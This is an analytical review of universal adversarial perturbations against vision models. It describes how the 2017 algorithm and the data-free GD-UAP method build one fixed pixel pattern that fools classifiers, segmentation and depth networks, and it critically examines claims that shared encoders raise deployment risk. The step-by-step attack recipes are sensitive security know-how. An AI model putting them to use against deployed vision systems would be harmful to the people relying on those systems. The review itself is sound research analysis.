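# Universal adversarial perturbations and the risk to deployed vision models that share features across tasks

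## Universal adversarial perturbations and how their success is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that alters a vision model's output on most of the images it is added to. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017) that such patterns exist for the leading photograph classifiers of the time. Most later work has kept the paper's definition, its limit on the size of the pattern and its measure of success, the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added.

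An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In the experiments below, the list is nearly always the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. The classifier is a deep neural network, a chain of layers in which each layer computes new numbers from the output of the one before. The numbers computed before the final output are called features. The network can be divided into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns those features into the output for one task. A classification head computes a score for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. A different head on the same encoder could return the outline of each object or the distance to every point in the scene.

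Most of the networks in the early studies are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute features by sliding small filters across the image. Vision transformers, a later design, cut the image into patches and compute each patch's features from its relations to all the others.

Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a classifier return a different label. An attacker using ordinary perturbations has to solve a new optimisation problem for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker does the computation once and then adds the same perturbation to every new image.

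How the attacker does that computation depends on their access to the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, so they usually make the perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights they do have. If the perturbation also works on the target, it transfers. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

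### The definition and the budget

Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and v for the perturbation, a list of numbers with one entry for every pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call v universal if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for images x drawn from the distribution of natural images

The first condition caps the size of v at ξ, the perturbation budget. The second requires the predicted label to change with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ = 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%. There is no fixed threshold for "most" images; the attacker chooses δ. The definition does not use the image's true label, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

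The subscript p sets how the size of v is measured. The field has settled on p = ∞, where the size of v is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The 2017 paper allows a change of at most 10, about 4% of that range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit as the popular choice, and papers often write it as 10/255.

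With p = 2, the size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The 2017 paper limits this to 2,000, which is again about 4% of the size of the average ImageNet validation image (about 50,000 by the same measure). The two limits are not equivalent. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains about 150,000 numbers, so a limit of 2,000 spread evenly allows a change of roughly 5 to each number, and some can change more if others change less. Both limits are stand-ins for invisibility. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns "quasi-imperceptible" and support the description with example pictures.

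### How the 2017 algorithm builds a pattern

The algorithm starts from v = 0 and a set of images (10,000 in the main experiments, or about ten per ImageNet category). It adds the current v to the first image and checks whether the predicted label has changed. If it has, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest further change that will push the image plus v across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label switches.

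Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) set out this inner step in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. For every rival label, the algorithm computes the gap between its score and the current label's score, then the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives the direction that closes the gap fastest, and its length gives the rate. Dividing the gap by this length estimates the distance to the boundary with that rival. The algorithm picks the nearest rival and steps straight towards it by that distance. The estimate assumes that scores change linearly with the pixels, which is only roughly true of a deep network, so the result approximates the smallest change. The 2017 paper borrows the calculation from DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images.

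The algorithm then adds the extra change to v. If the sum exceeds the budget, the algorithm projects v back by replacing it with the closest vector that fits. For the p = ∞ budget, this means clipping each entry, so with a limit of 10, an entry of 13 becomes 10 and an entry of −12 becomes −10. The algorithm then moves to the next image. At the end of each pass, it measures the fooling rate over the whole set and starts another pass if the rate is below 1 − δ.

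An image whose label flips early in a pass may flip back later, because further additions and clipping keep changing v. This is one reason for making several passes. The procedure also stops at the first pattern that is good enough, without looking for the smallest one, and the result depends on the order of the images. Five shufflings of the same set produced five different patterns for the network GoogLeNet. The normalised inner product of any two patterns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. Finding one universal perturbation for a network therefore reveals little about the others, which may partly explain why retraining a network on a stock of ready-made patterns gave it only modest protection.

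Working through images one at a time is slow, and most later methods instead update v in batches, much as one trains a network's weights. For each batch, they compute how the average classification loss changes with v, adjust v to raise the loss, and clip it.

### Results on unseen images and on other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of six networks and tested every perturbation on all six. They tested on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, none of which they had used to compute the perturbations. The table gives the fooling rates at the budget of 10, rounded to whole per cents. Rows show the network each perturbation was computed for, and columns show the network it was tested on.

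| Made on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78 | 74 | 58 | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| VGG-16 | 73 | 78 | 63 | 57 | 56 | 63 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 47 | 84 | 51 | 46 | 46 |
| GoogLeNet | 40 | 39 | 46 | 79 | 44 | 46 |
| CaffeNet | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 | 93 | 74 |
| VGG-F | 42 | 42 | 47 | 48 | 72 | 94 |

The diagonal is the white-box case, and before rounding it runs from 77.8% to 93.7%. Rates on the images used to compute the patterns were at most two points higher, so the patterns had hardly overfitted. On CaffeNet, under the p = 2 budget, the universal pattern changed the label of 85% of images and a random pattern changed about 10%, so noise in general does not explain the effect. "Universal adversarial perturbations" attributes the difference to regularities in the shape of the decision boundary around different images. A pattern can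 exploit these regularities even when it is computed from fairly few images. One computed from only 500, fewer than one per category, still changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the validation set.

The off-diagonal rates measure transfer, and they depend heavily on the surrogate. "Universal adversarial perturbations" highlights the VGG-19 pattern, which changed more than 53% of labels on every other network, and concludes that adding it to an image is likely to make an unknown network fail too. The VGG-16 results support this conclusion equally well, but the GoogLeNet results do not, since that pattern stayed below 50% on all five other networks. The highest transfer rates, above 70%, occur between similar networks: VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, and VGG-F and CaffeNet.

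Later groups that reran the 2017 method got weaker transfer. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a pattern made on VGG-19 changed 35% of GoogLeNet's labels and 28% of ResNet-152's, compared with 53.6% and 58.0% in the original table. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 37% and 30%. Using 500 images, both groups reached about 16% on GoogLeNet, roughly half the original figure for that number of images. These are not exact replications, because the copies of the networks probably differed and small implementation choices matter. But the two reruns agree quite closely, and I think a third is a more likely transfer rate than a half for the 2017 method outside a network's own family.

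Zhang, Xu and colleagues have since raised these success rates by computing the pattern against many slightly altered copies of the surrogate, so that it does not depend on one exact set of weights. At the same budget, and again using 10,000 images, their patterns changed between 92.9% and 98.4% of labels on the networks they were computed from, across five convolutional networks. On GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to change 88% of labels. The patterns also transferred better to other networks. The VGG-19 pattern changed 98% of labels on VGG-19 itself, but only 60% on GoogLeNet and 56% on ResNet-152, compared with 37% and 30% on those two networks in their re-run of the 2017 method.

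That gap is wider for vision transformers. *FG-UAP* (2022), whose method drives the features of all images in a common direction, reports white-box fooling rates of 83% to 93% on three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. Perturbations made on convolutional networks changed only 13% to 32% of DeiT labels, and the best rate between different DeiT models was only 37%. Perturbations made on DeiT fooled convolutional networks at rates of 22% to 57%. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) still lists poor transfer among the known limits of universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks.

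### Dominant labels

The wrong labels follow a clear pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with a point for every label and an arrow from label i to label j whenever most images of class i received label j after the perturbation. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all the arrows led to a single label, which they called a dominant label. The algorithm did not target these labels, since it accepts any change of label.

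*FG-UAP* reports how often its perturbations led networks to give different images the same label. Without a perturbation, each ImageNet category accounts for about 0.1% of the images. With one, the most frequent label was assigned to 35% of all images on AlexNet, 51% on ResNet-50, and 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19. That label was "brain coral" for VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. In all nine networks, the most frequent label was also the one the network returned for the perturbation alone.

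Researchers disagree about why this happens. The 2017 paper hypothesises that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so pushing an image in almost any direction tends to move it into one of them. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) argues that this cannot explain some of the observed behaviour, and finds instead that the pattern contributes more to the network's response than the photograph does. The *FG-UAP* result for the pattern alone fits this second explanation better.

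An attacker may also choose the label in advance. The success of such a targeted attack is measured by the targeted fooling rate, the share of images the model assigns to the chosen label. *FG-UAP* tested ten randomly chosen labels on VGG-16 and reached rates between 73% and 84%, compared with 94% for "brain coral". Choosing the label in advance therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, though not by much on this network.

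### Fooling rate and error rate

The fooling rate is the share of images for which the perturbation changes the network's prediction, while the error rate is the share for which the prediction doesn't match the true label. An invented example with ten predictions shows how the two rates can differ.

| True label | Before | After | Label changed? | Wrong after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | coral | yes | yes |
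| bus | bus | coral | yes | yes |
| owl | owl | coral | yes | yes |
| cup | bowl | coral | yes | yes |
| wolf | husky | coral | yes | yes |
| coral | sponge | coral | yes | no |
| lamp | vase | vase | no | yes |
| pier | bridge | bridge | no | yes |
| coral | coral | coral | no | no |
| piano | piano | piano | no | no |

Six of the ten labels change, so the fooling rate is 60%. The perturbation raises the error rate from 50% to 70%, an increase of only 20 points. The fooling rate includes the cup and the wolf, which the network had already misclassified, and the sixth image, which the perturbation corrects. If the attacker wanted the label "coral", the score under Weng and colleagues' definition is five out of eight, because it excludes the two pictures that really show coral.

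The relation is simple to state in general. Let c be the share of images that go from a wrong label to the right one, and d the share that keep the same wrong label. Then

error rate after = fooling rate − c + d

In the table this is 60 − 10 + 20 = 70. When most images end up in a few dominant labels, c must be small, because few of the photographs show those objects. A fooling rate of 93.7% therefore implies that the network is wrong almost all of the time. The fooling rate alone doesn't determine the added error, which also depends on how accurate the network was before. This distinction matters more at fooling rates of 30% or 40%, which are typical of transfer. Images close to a decision boundary flip most easily, and the network was plausibly also least reliable on these images to start with.

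The literature does not define success consistently. The abstract of the 2017 paper describes images as misclassified, but its tables count changed labels. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) defines a universal perturbation in terms of wrong labels. Success rates reported for the same network in two papers can therefore measure different quantities.

An average over all images also hides differences between classes. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) reported an average fooling rate of 46% for their attack on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% in 77 of the ImageNet classes and above 80% in 37. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found the same unevenness in a small network with 100 classes, many of which kept a high accuracy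 under a universal perturbation. The 2017 paper's remark that its strongest patterns work "more than 9 times out of 10" for any natural image is too strong, because a change of label in nine tenths of the images does not mean that each image, or each kind of object, has a nine-in-ten chance of changing label.

### Universal over images, models and tasks

In the original definition, a perturbation is "universal" if a single pattern works against one network on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they also worked, to some extent, on networks other than the one used to produce them. Neither property implies that a pattern will work across tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that universal perturbations can compromise several machine learning tasks at once, but all their experiments are on ImageNet classification.

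The fooling rate is of little help in comparing attacks across tasks, because it counts how often an image's single predicted label changes. Depth-estimation networks return a distance for every pixel, and segmentation networks return a label for every pixel. Researchers therefore have to use each task's own accuracy score, and a drop in one score does not translate into a drop in another. The claim that an attack works across tasks is also ambiguous. It may mean that a single pattern disturbs models for several tasks, or only that a single procedure can produce a new pattern for each of them. The data-free method that Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu published in 2018 fits the second meaning, since it produces a separate pattern for each model.

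## The 2018 claim of increased risk and its premises

In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) tested their data-free method, GD-UAP, on object recognition, segmentation and depth estimation. They concluded in the abstract that deep learning models "are now at an increased risk", because the method covers several tasks and needs no training data. They repeated the sentence in the journal version, published under the same title (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2019). The conclusion depends partly on measurements and partly on assumptions about attackers and products.

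### How GD-UAP makes a pattern without labels

The 2017 algorithm needs images because it is designed to change their labels. Mopuri and colleagues instead look for a pattern that produces the largest possible activations (the features at each layer) across many layers when the network receives only the pattern. They expect a pattern that strongly activates many filters by itself to do the same when added to a photograph. If so, the features carry less information about the photograph, and the head computes its output from these disturbed features, whatever its task is.

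The loss, the quantity that the optimisation makes as small as possible, is

Loss(δ) = −log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ξ

Here δ is the perturbation, lᵢ(δ) is the list of activations at layer i when δ is the input, and the product runs over the chosen layers. The size ‖·‖₂ is the p = 2 measure from the 2017 definition, and the budget ξ is again 10. The loss equals −Σᵢ log ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂, so it falls whenever the activations of any layer grow.

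Mopuri and colleagues report that the product gave stronger patterns than a sum of the layers' activations. One possible reason is that a sum depends mostly on the layers with the largest activations. Suppose one layer has activations of size 2 and another of size 200. Doubling the small layer's activations adds only 2 to the sum, while a 10% rise in the large layer's activations adds 20. In the logarithm of the product, the doubling adds 0.69 and the 10% rise adds 0.10. The product therefore gives more weight to patterns that disturb all the layers.

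The formula does not use labels, photographs or the head's output, so the same code can run on a classifier, a segmentation network or a depth network, as long as the network has convolutional layers. The code needs the network's weights to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so a black-box attacker needs a surrogate network.

The computation goes as follows:

1. Start from a random pattern with every value between −10 and 10, and keep the network's weights fixed.
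2. Feed the pattern to the network and compute the loss from the convolutional layers. In GoogLeNet and ResNet, which consist of repeated blocks, use only the last layer of each block, which costs less and works about as well.
3. Change the pattern in the direction that lowers the loss, then clip every value to the budget.
4. If the pattern has saturated, halve it.
5. Repeat until the pattern stops improving on a set of test images.

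Many values in the pattern reach the limit of 10 or −10 early on, and clipping then removes any further outward change. GD-UAP therefore halves the pattern when the share of values at the limit has almost stopped growing. Halving brings every value into the range from −5 to 5, which keeps the shape of the pattern and gives the optimisation room to change it.

GD-UAP revises *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017), an earlier method from the same laboratory. *Fast Feature Fool* used the mean activation of each layer where GD-UAP uses the L2 norm, and it rescaled the pattern every 300 steps whether or not the pattern had saturated. When Mopuri and colleagues compared the two losses under the newer optimisation, this time with training images as input, the newer loss raised fooling rates by 1 to 5 points on three networks.

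### What the method still takes from data

The loss has no lowest value, so the algorithm needs a separate stopping rule. At intervals, it adds the current pattern to 1,000 images and measures how much the model's outputs change. It stops when this change no longer increases and returns the best of the recent patterns. The images come from a collection unrelated to the model's training data: Pascal VOC photographs for the ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet photographs for the segmentation networks, and pictures of places for the depth networks, which were trained on street scenes.

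"Data-free" therefore means free of training data. Mopuri and colleagues reasonably assume that an attacker can find 1,000 unrelated images. The stopping rule matters more for the claim that the method is independent of the task, because although the loss does not use the head, the rule depends on the model's final output and on a measure of how much that output has changed. An attacker who had only an encoder would need a different rule.

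The strongest "data-free" results also use a little information about the training set. When the pattern is optimised alone, the network's input has values only between −10 and 10, but in an attack the input is a photograph with values from 0 to 255 plus the pattern. A pattern that works alone may be too weak when added to a photograph. Mopuri and colleagues therefore use what they call the range prior, adding the pattern to random noise during the optimisation and maximising the activations for the two together. The noise has the same mean as the training images, and its spread puts 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255.

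With the data prior, real training images replace the noise. The loss stays the same and still uses no labels, but the attack is no longer data-free. For segmentation, the training images were unbalanced, since 65.4% of their pixels belong to the category "background". A pattern computed on those images is optimized mainly to disturb background, so Mopuri and colleagues also tried a selection of 2,833 images with more objects in them.

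### The generalized fooling rate

To measure success in the same way on all three tasks, Mopuri and colleagues defined a generalized fooling rate (GFR). Let M be an accuracy score for the task, running from 0 to a maximum R. Such a score normally compares a model's output with the truth. The GFR puts the model's own output on the clean image in the place of the truth:

GFR(M) = (R − M(perturbed output, clean output)) / R

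If the segmentation score runs from 0 to 1, and the segmentations before and after the perturbation have an agreement score of 0.20, the rate is (1 − 0.20)/1, or 80%. For object recognition, M is the share of images that keep their label, so the formula gives the ordinary fooling rate.

In segmentation, the GFR is based on the mean intersection over union (mean IoU) of the network's outputs before and after the perturbation, so a GFR of 80% does not mean that 80% of images or pixels changed. For each category, the IoU is the number of pixels that both outputs assign to the category divided by the number that at least one of them does. The mean gives every category equal weight, whatever its size. If a network labels 100 pixels as "car" before the perturbation and 100 after it, with 60 in common, the IoU for "car" is 60/140, or 0.43. That category alone would give a GFR of 57%, although the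 network dropped only 40 of its original 100 car pixels.

Like the fooling rate it extends, the GFR measures change in a network's output rather than error. Random noise within the same budget gave a GFR of 14.29% on the segmentation network FCN-Alex, but the network's mean IoU against the true segmentation fell only from 46.21% to 45.72%. Most of the measured change left accuracy about the same, so every GFR should be reported alongside the random-noise baseline. The formula also requires a score with an upper limit, which excludes several common measures of depth error.

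### Results on the three tasks

The table gives the GFR, in per cent, for patterns tested on the network they were made for, at a budget of 10. For recognition, this is the ordinary fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The score is mean IoU for segmentation and, for depth, the share of pixels where two depth values differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

| Task | Network | Random noise | No data | Range prior | Training images |
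|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.88 | 87.02 | 91.54 |
| Recognition | VGG-F | 12.62 | 85.96 | 91.91 | 92.64 |
| Recognition | GoogLeNet | 10.29 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 |
| Recognition | VGG-16 | 8.62 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.77 |
| Recognition | VGG-19 | 8.40 | 40.68 | 64.67 | 75.51 |
| Recognition | ResNet-152 | 8.99 | 29.78 | 37.3 | 66.68 |
| Segmentation | FCN-Alex | 14.29 | 80.15 | 86.57 | 85.96 |
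| Segmentation | FCN-8s-VGG | 9.24 | 49.42 | 55.04 | 61.15 |
| Segmentation | DL-VGG | 10.66 | 55.90 | 58.96 | 44.82 |
| Segmentation | DL-RN101 | 8.8 | 37.06 | 35.6 | 58.62 |
| Depth | Monodepth-VGG | 0.4 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| Depth | Monodepth-ResNet50 | 2 | 21.3 | 47.6 | 24.3 |

Every pattern did clearly better than random noise, so the effect is real in all three tasks. Its size varies a great deal.

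For recognition, patterns made with the range prior have a mean white-box fooling rate of 69.24% over the six networks, and a mean rate of 45.13% on networks other than the one used to make the pattern. Mopuri and colleagues call these rates "alarmingly significant". Without the range prior, the white-box mean is about 58%, and on three of the six networks the pattern changes the label for fewer than half of the images.

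The attack was weakest on ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks, where the pattern made for that network changed 37.3% of labels. The patterns made for CaffeNet and VGG-F changed more (38.57% and 40.72%), so knowing ResNet-152's weights gave an attacker using this loss no advantage. ResNet-152 is still not robust, because the 2017 method had changed 84% of its labels with the help of training images. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) treat random crops of the unfinished pattern as if they were photographs. Without training data, their patterns changed 85.65% of ResNet-152's labels, but only 9.54% of a vision transformer's.

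GD-UAP's reported figures are less stable than their two decimal places suggest. The 2018 paper gives 63.08% on VGG-16 and 71.44% on GoogLeNet, while Lee and colleagues list 90.01% and 45.87% for the same method. They do not explain the differences. Different copies of the networks or different settings could be the cause. The averages over the networks are closer together than the individual figures.

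The four segmentation networks build on encoders designed for classification: FCN-Alex on AlexNet, FCN-8s-VGG and DL-VGG on VGG-16, and DL-RN101 on ResNet-101. The test set has 736 images and 21 categories. The older, simpler network was again affected most. With the range prior, FCN-Alex's mean IoU against the ground truth fell from 46.21% to 10.37%, while DL-RN101's fell from 74.94% to 58.66%, which was still higher than FCN-Alex's score on clean images.

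Training images helped less reliably than in recognition. For DL-VGG, they lowered the GFR from 55.90% to 44.82%, but selecting images with less background raised it to 66.68%. The optimisation only maximises activations, so a pattern's success depends on whether the training images contain what the attacker wants to disturb.

Monodepth is a network that estimates depth from a single photograph of a street. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions of it and tested the attacks on 697 images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. Perturbations made without any data gave GFRs of 15.3% and 21.3%, meaning that those shares of the pixels received a depth that differed from the original prediction by a factor of 1.25 or more.

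Mopuri and colleagues compare the attacked networks' performance with that of a simple fallback, which ignores the photograph and predicts the average depth of the training set. They write that the attacks push the networks below this fallback, which is true only of some patterns and measures. With the range prior, Monodepth-ResNet50 did worse than the fallback on four of the six measures reported, but Monodepth-VGG did better on all six under both patterns made without training images.

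The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Monodepth-ResNet50, the range prior gave twice the GFR of the pattern made with training images but only about a third of the squared relative error (3.3 against 10.3). The pattern made with training images changed the predicted depth of fewer pixels, but by much more. Mopuri and colleagues observed that this pattern often made the network miss nearby objects completely and place them far away. For a car, that would be a worse mistake than a slight error across the whole scene, but it would not show up in a count of changed pixels.

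### Five premises behind the claim

Mopuri and colleagues do not set out their argument in steps. The version below is a reconstruction and not theirs, and it includes what the conclusion needs as well as what they state:

1. One fixed pattern changes a model's output on most images.
2. An attacker can make such a pattern without training data and without a goal specific to the task, because the pattern works by disturbing features.
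3. Deployed models share this weakness, and they share it more where they share features.
4. An attacker can get the pattern into the input of a deployed system.
5. The changed outputs do harm.

Therefore models in use are at increased risk.

The recognition experiments support the claim that a fixed pattern changes most outputs, since patterns that used the range prior did so on five of six networks. The experiments on the other two tasks measure something different. In segmentation, for example, a GFR of 55% is an average amount of disagreement, so it does not show whether the pattern affected most images or ruined the output for some and left the rest intact. The paper shows examples of failure for all three tasks, including a street scene and a picture in which the outlines of the people remain under every version of the pattern.

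The evidence is strongest for the claim that the attacker needs neither training data nor a task-specific goal. Mopuri and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm on GoogLeNet without photographs. With no input it failed to converge, and with range-matched noise it reached a fooling rate of 10.56%, about what a random perturbation achieves. GD-UAP reached 71.44% with the same noise. Mopuri and colleagues also gave the 2017 algorithm 10,000 photographs of places to attack networks trained on ImageNet. Its perturbations changed 73.09% of CaffeNet's labels and 28.17% of GoogLeNet's, compared with 87.02% and 71.44% for GD-UAP.

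The abstract overstates this by describing it as an advantage in the black-box setting. GD-UAP's two figures in that comparison are white-box results, so both attackers had the target's weights and lacked only the right set of photographs. When the attacker has ImageNet photographs but lacks the target's weights, the 2017 method does better in the published figures. The transfer rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for it average about 52% across the same six networks, compared with 45% for GD-UAP. Later reruns found weaker transfer for the 2017 method, so the true difference may be small and could favor either method.

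The paper offers only indirect evidence about deployed models. Its mean transfer rate of 45% shows that networks with different designs share part of the weakness, but all six were public research models trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A company's model may have different training data, a different set of outputs and some processing of images before they reach it. Mopuri and colleagues also did not test whether models that share more features share more of the weakness, because they never compared tasks that use one encoder with tasks that use separate ones. Their layer-by-layer analysis found that the disturbance grows with depth, but it covered only VGG-16, a network with one head.

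They assume that an attacker can get the pattern into a system. In their experiments, they add it to the image's pixel values directly before the network receives the image. For attacks outside the laboratory, they cite earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues, who found that adversarial images can still fool a classifier when the images reach it through a camera. That work used a separate perturbation for each image, so its result applies to universal patterns only by analogy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had gone a little further with their 2017 paper. They published a video of universal perturbations working on a smartphone and wrote that adversaries could apply them fairly easily in real environments, but they reported no success rates there.

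The paper does not measure harm either. Its introduction mentions autonomous driving. *From Expert to Amateur*, a summary for general readers from the authors' institute, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, goes further. It names medical diagnosis and driving as uses at stake and describes noise that can "completely decimate" a network's ability to tell things apart. That description fits VGG-F, which changed its label on nine images in ten, but not a depth network that gave much the same distance as before for about four fifths of its pixels. Whether a wrong label or distance leads to an accident depends on the rest of the vehicle or clinic, which the experiments did not include.

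The conclusion requires all five premises. A pattern with a 90% fooling rate adds no risk to a product whose input an attacker cannot reach, and little to one that discards implausible outputs. The paper contributes the claims about patterns and how to make them. The other premises rest on what seemed plausible about deployment in 2018.

### What "generalises across tasks" can mean

Mopuri and colleagues write that their objective "generalizes across multiple tasks". This may mean that one procedure can produce perturbations for several tasks, or that a single perturbation works on several tasks. A single perturbation may work across tasks that share an encoder or across tasks that use different encoders. Each of these three properties lets an attacker do different things.

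| Property | Meaning | Experiment that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Task-general method | One procedure makes a separate pattern for each task's model | Run the procedure on models for several tasks and test each pattern on its own model |
| Same-encoder transfer | One pattern disrupts several tasks whose heads use the same encoder | Make one pattern, then measure every head on that encoder |
| Cross-encoder transfer | One pattern disrupts models built on different encoders | Make one pattern, then test it on models with other encoders, including models for other tasks |

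The 2018 paper demonstrates a task-general method, but it describes the resulting patterns as "task specific, image-agnostic adversarial perturbations". The caption of its overview picture limits their transfer to other models for the same task, and no experiment in the paper applies a single pattern to two tasks. In the public release, *Code for the paper Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri and colleagues also keep separate folders for classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and users place each ready-made pattern in the folder for its task.

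The paper shows transfer between encoders only for recognition, where a pattern made on VGG-16 changed labels on GoogLeNet. In its predecessor, Mopuri and Garg made patterns on networks trained to recognise objects and tested them on networks of the same design trained to recognise places, which have different weights and labels. The fooling rate differed from the original by about 4 points on VGG-16, 6 on GoogLeNet and 19 on CaffeNet. For patterns from the 2017 method, the differences were 19, 25 and 30 points. This is the closest either paper comes to a test across tasks, but recognising places is still classification, and a head that returns one label may react to disturbed features differently from one that returns a depth for every pixel.

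The 2018 study could have tested whether perturbations transfer across tasks. It included a VGG-16 classifier and two segmentation networks built on VGG-16, so adding the classifier's perturbation to the segmentation networks' input images would have given a first answer. But this would not have shown transfer between tasks that share an encoder, because each network had its own trained weights. Showing that requires a single set of encoder weights with several task heads attached.

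Other descriptions of the work blur the distinction. IISc's *Task agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a project page with nearly the same text as the abstract, applies "task agnostic" to the perturbations, although the property belongs to the loss. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that GD-UAP "can generalize across multiple vision tasks", which a reader could take in any of the three senses. Both phrases are defensible as shorthand, but they become misleading when someone infers that one pattern could disable a whole product.

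A car might run three separate networks on the same camera image, one to recognise signs, one to find the road and one to estimate distance. A task-general method gives the attacker a separate pattern for each network, but attacking all three at once means adding every pattern to the same image. If each pattern uses the full budget of 10, their sum can change a pixel value by as much as 30, and cutting it back to 10 would probably weaken all three. A single pattern that disturbed all three networks would avoid this problem, but the 2018 experiments do not establish whether one exists.

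### Increased compared with what

"Increased risk" could mean that attacks take fewer resources than they did before the method existed, or that models that share features are at greater risk than models that do not.

There is good evidence that attacks came to need less computation. Mopuri and Garg timed their method against the 2017 algorithm on the same graphics card. Their patterns took between 54 and 128 seconds, while the 2017 algorithm took about one hour on the two smaller networks and nearly four hours on GoogLeNet. GD-UAP changed the loss and the rescaling but kept the basic procedure. Mopuri and colleagues published its code and finished patterns, so an attacker who uses one of these networks as a surrogate does not have to compute anything. GD-UAP also widened the choice of targets. Mopuri and colleagues believed it was the first algorithm for universal attacks on convolutional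 networks that predict quantities, such as distance, instead of categories.

Later researchers have mostly understood the advance this way. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) describes data-free techniques as more applicable in the real world because an attacker usually lacks the target's data. Lee and colleagues give the same reason for continuing the work, and by 2025 the lack of data had become a small handicap. They compared their data-free patterns with those of a strong method that uses ImageNet photographs, at the same budget. The data-free patterns had the higher average fooling rate for four of the five surrogates, the networks used to make the patterns. Each average covered five networks, including the surrogate itself.

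How much the saving in data and computing matters is less certain. An attacker computes a universal pattern once, so a few hours of computing were never a serious obstacle. ImageNet photographs are easy to obtain, and an attacker doesn't need many. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets that reached fooling rates of about 60% from 64 images. The saving is greater where the training data are private, as with medical scans or a manufacturer's own recordings, but then the weights are usually private too, and GD-UAP needs the weights of the target or of a good surrogate. If the main obstacle is access to the model or its input, reducing the data and computing needed changes the risk very little.

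The 2018 paper provides no evidence on whether shared features are riskier than separate ones. The reason given in its abstract, that the objective works for several tasks without training data, concerns how much effort an attack takes, and it would hold equally well if every product had its own encoder. Showing that sharing increases the risk would require building the same set of tasks twice, once on a common encoder and once on separate encoders of similar accuracy, and subjecting both versions to the same attack with the same budget. Finding that one pattern disrupts every head on a common encoder would not be enough, because the pattern might also transfer to the separate encoders. The products would then fail together in either case, and sharing would have added little to the risk.

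## Shared features and how one disturbance reaches several tasks

One pattern can disrupt several tasks on a shared encoder only if it changes the encoder's features on most images and those changes affect the output of more than one head. Researchers have mostly studied how one pattern can affect many images. Some explain it by the shape of the decision boundary, others by the kind of features that networks learn. Both explanations come from experiments on classifiers, so applying them to several tasks is an extrapolation.

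### Boundaries that face the same way

The smallest change that alters an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction (the normal) shows how the nearest part of the boundary is oriented. If these directions were unrelated from image to image, the best universal pattern would need to be about as large as random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet image, ten times the limit of 2,000 at which their universal patterns worked.

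They therefore compared the boundary normals directly on the network CaffeNet. They computed the normal r(x) for many validation images, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix fall slowly when the columns point in unrelated directions, and quickly when most columns are close to mixtures of a few common directions. The values fell quickly for the normals but slowly for random columns, so most of the normals lie near a low-dimensional subspace, a small part of the space of all possible pixel changes.

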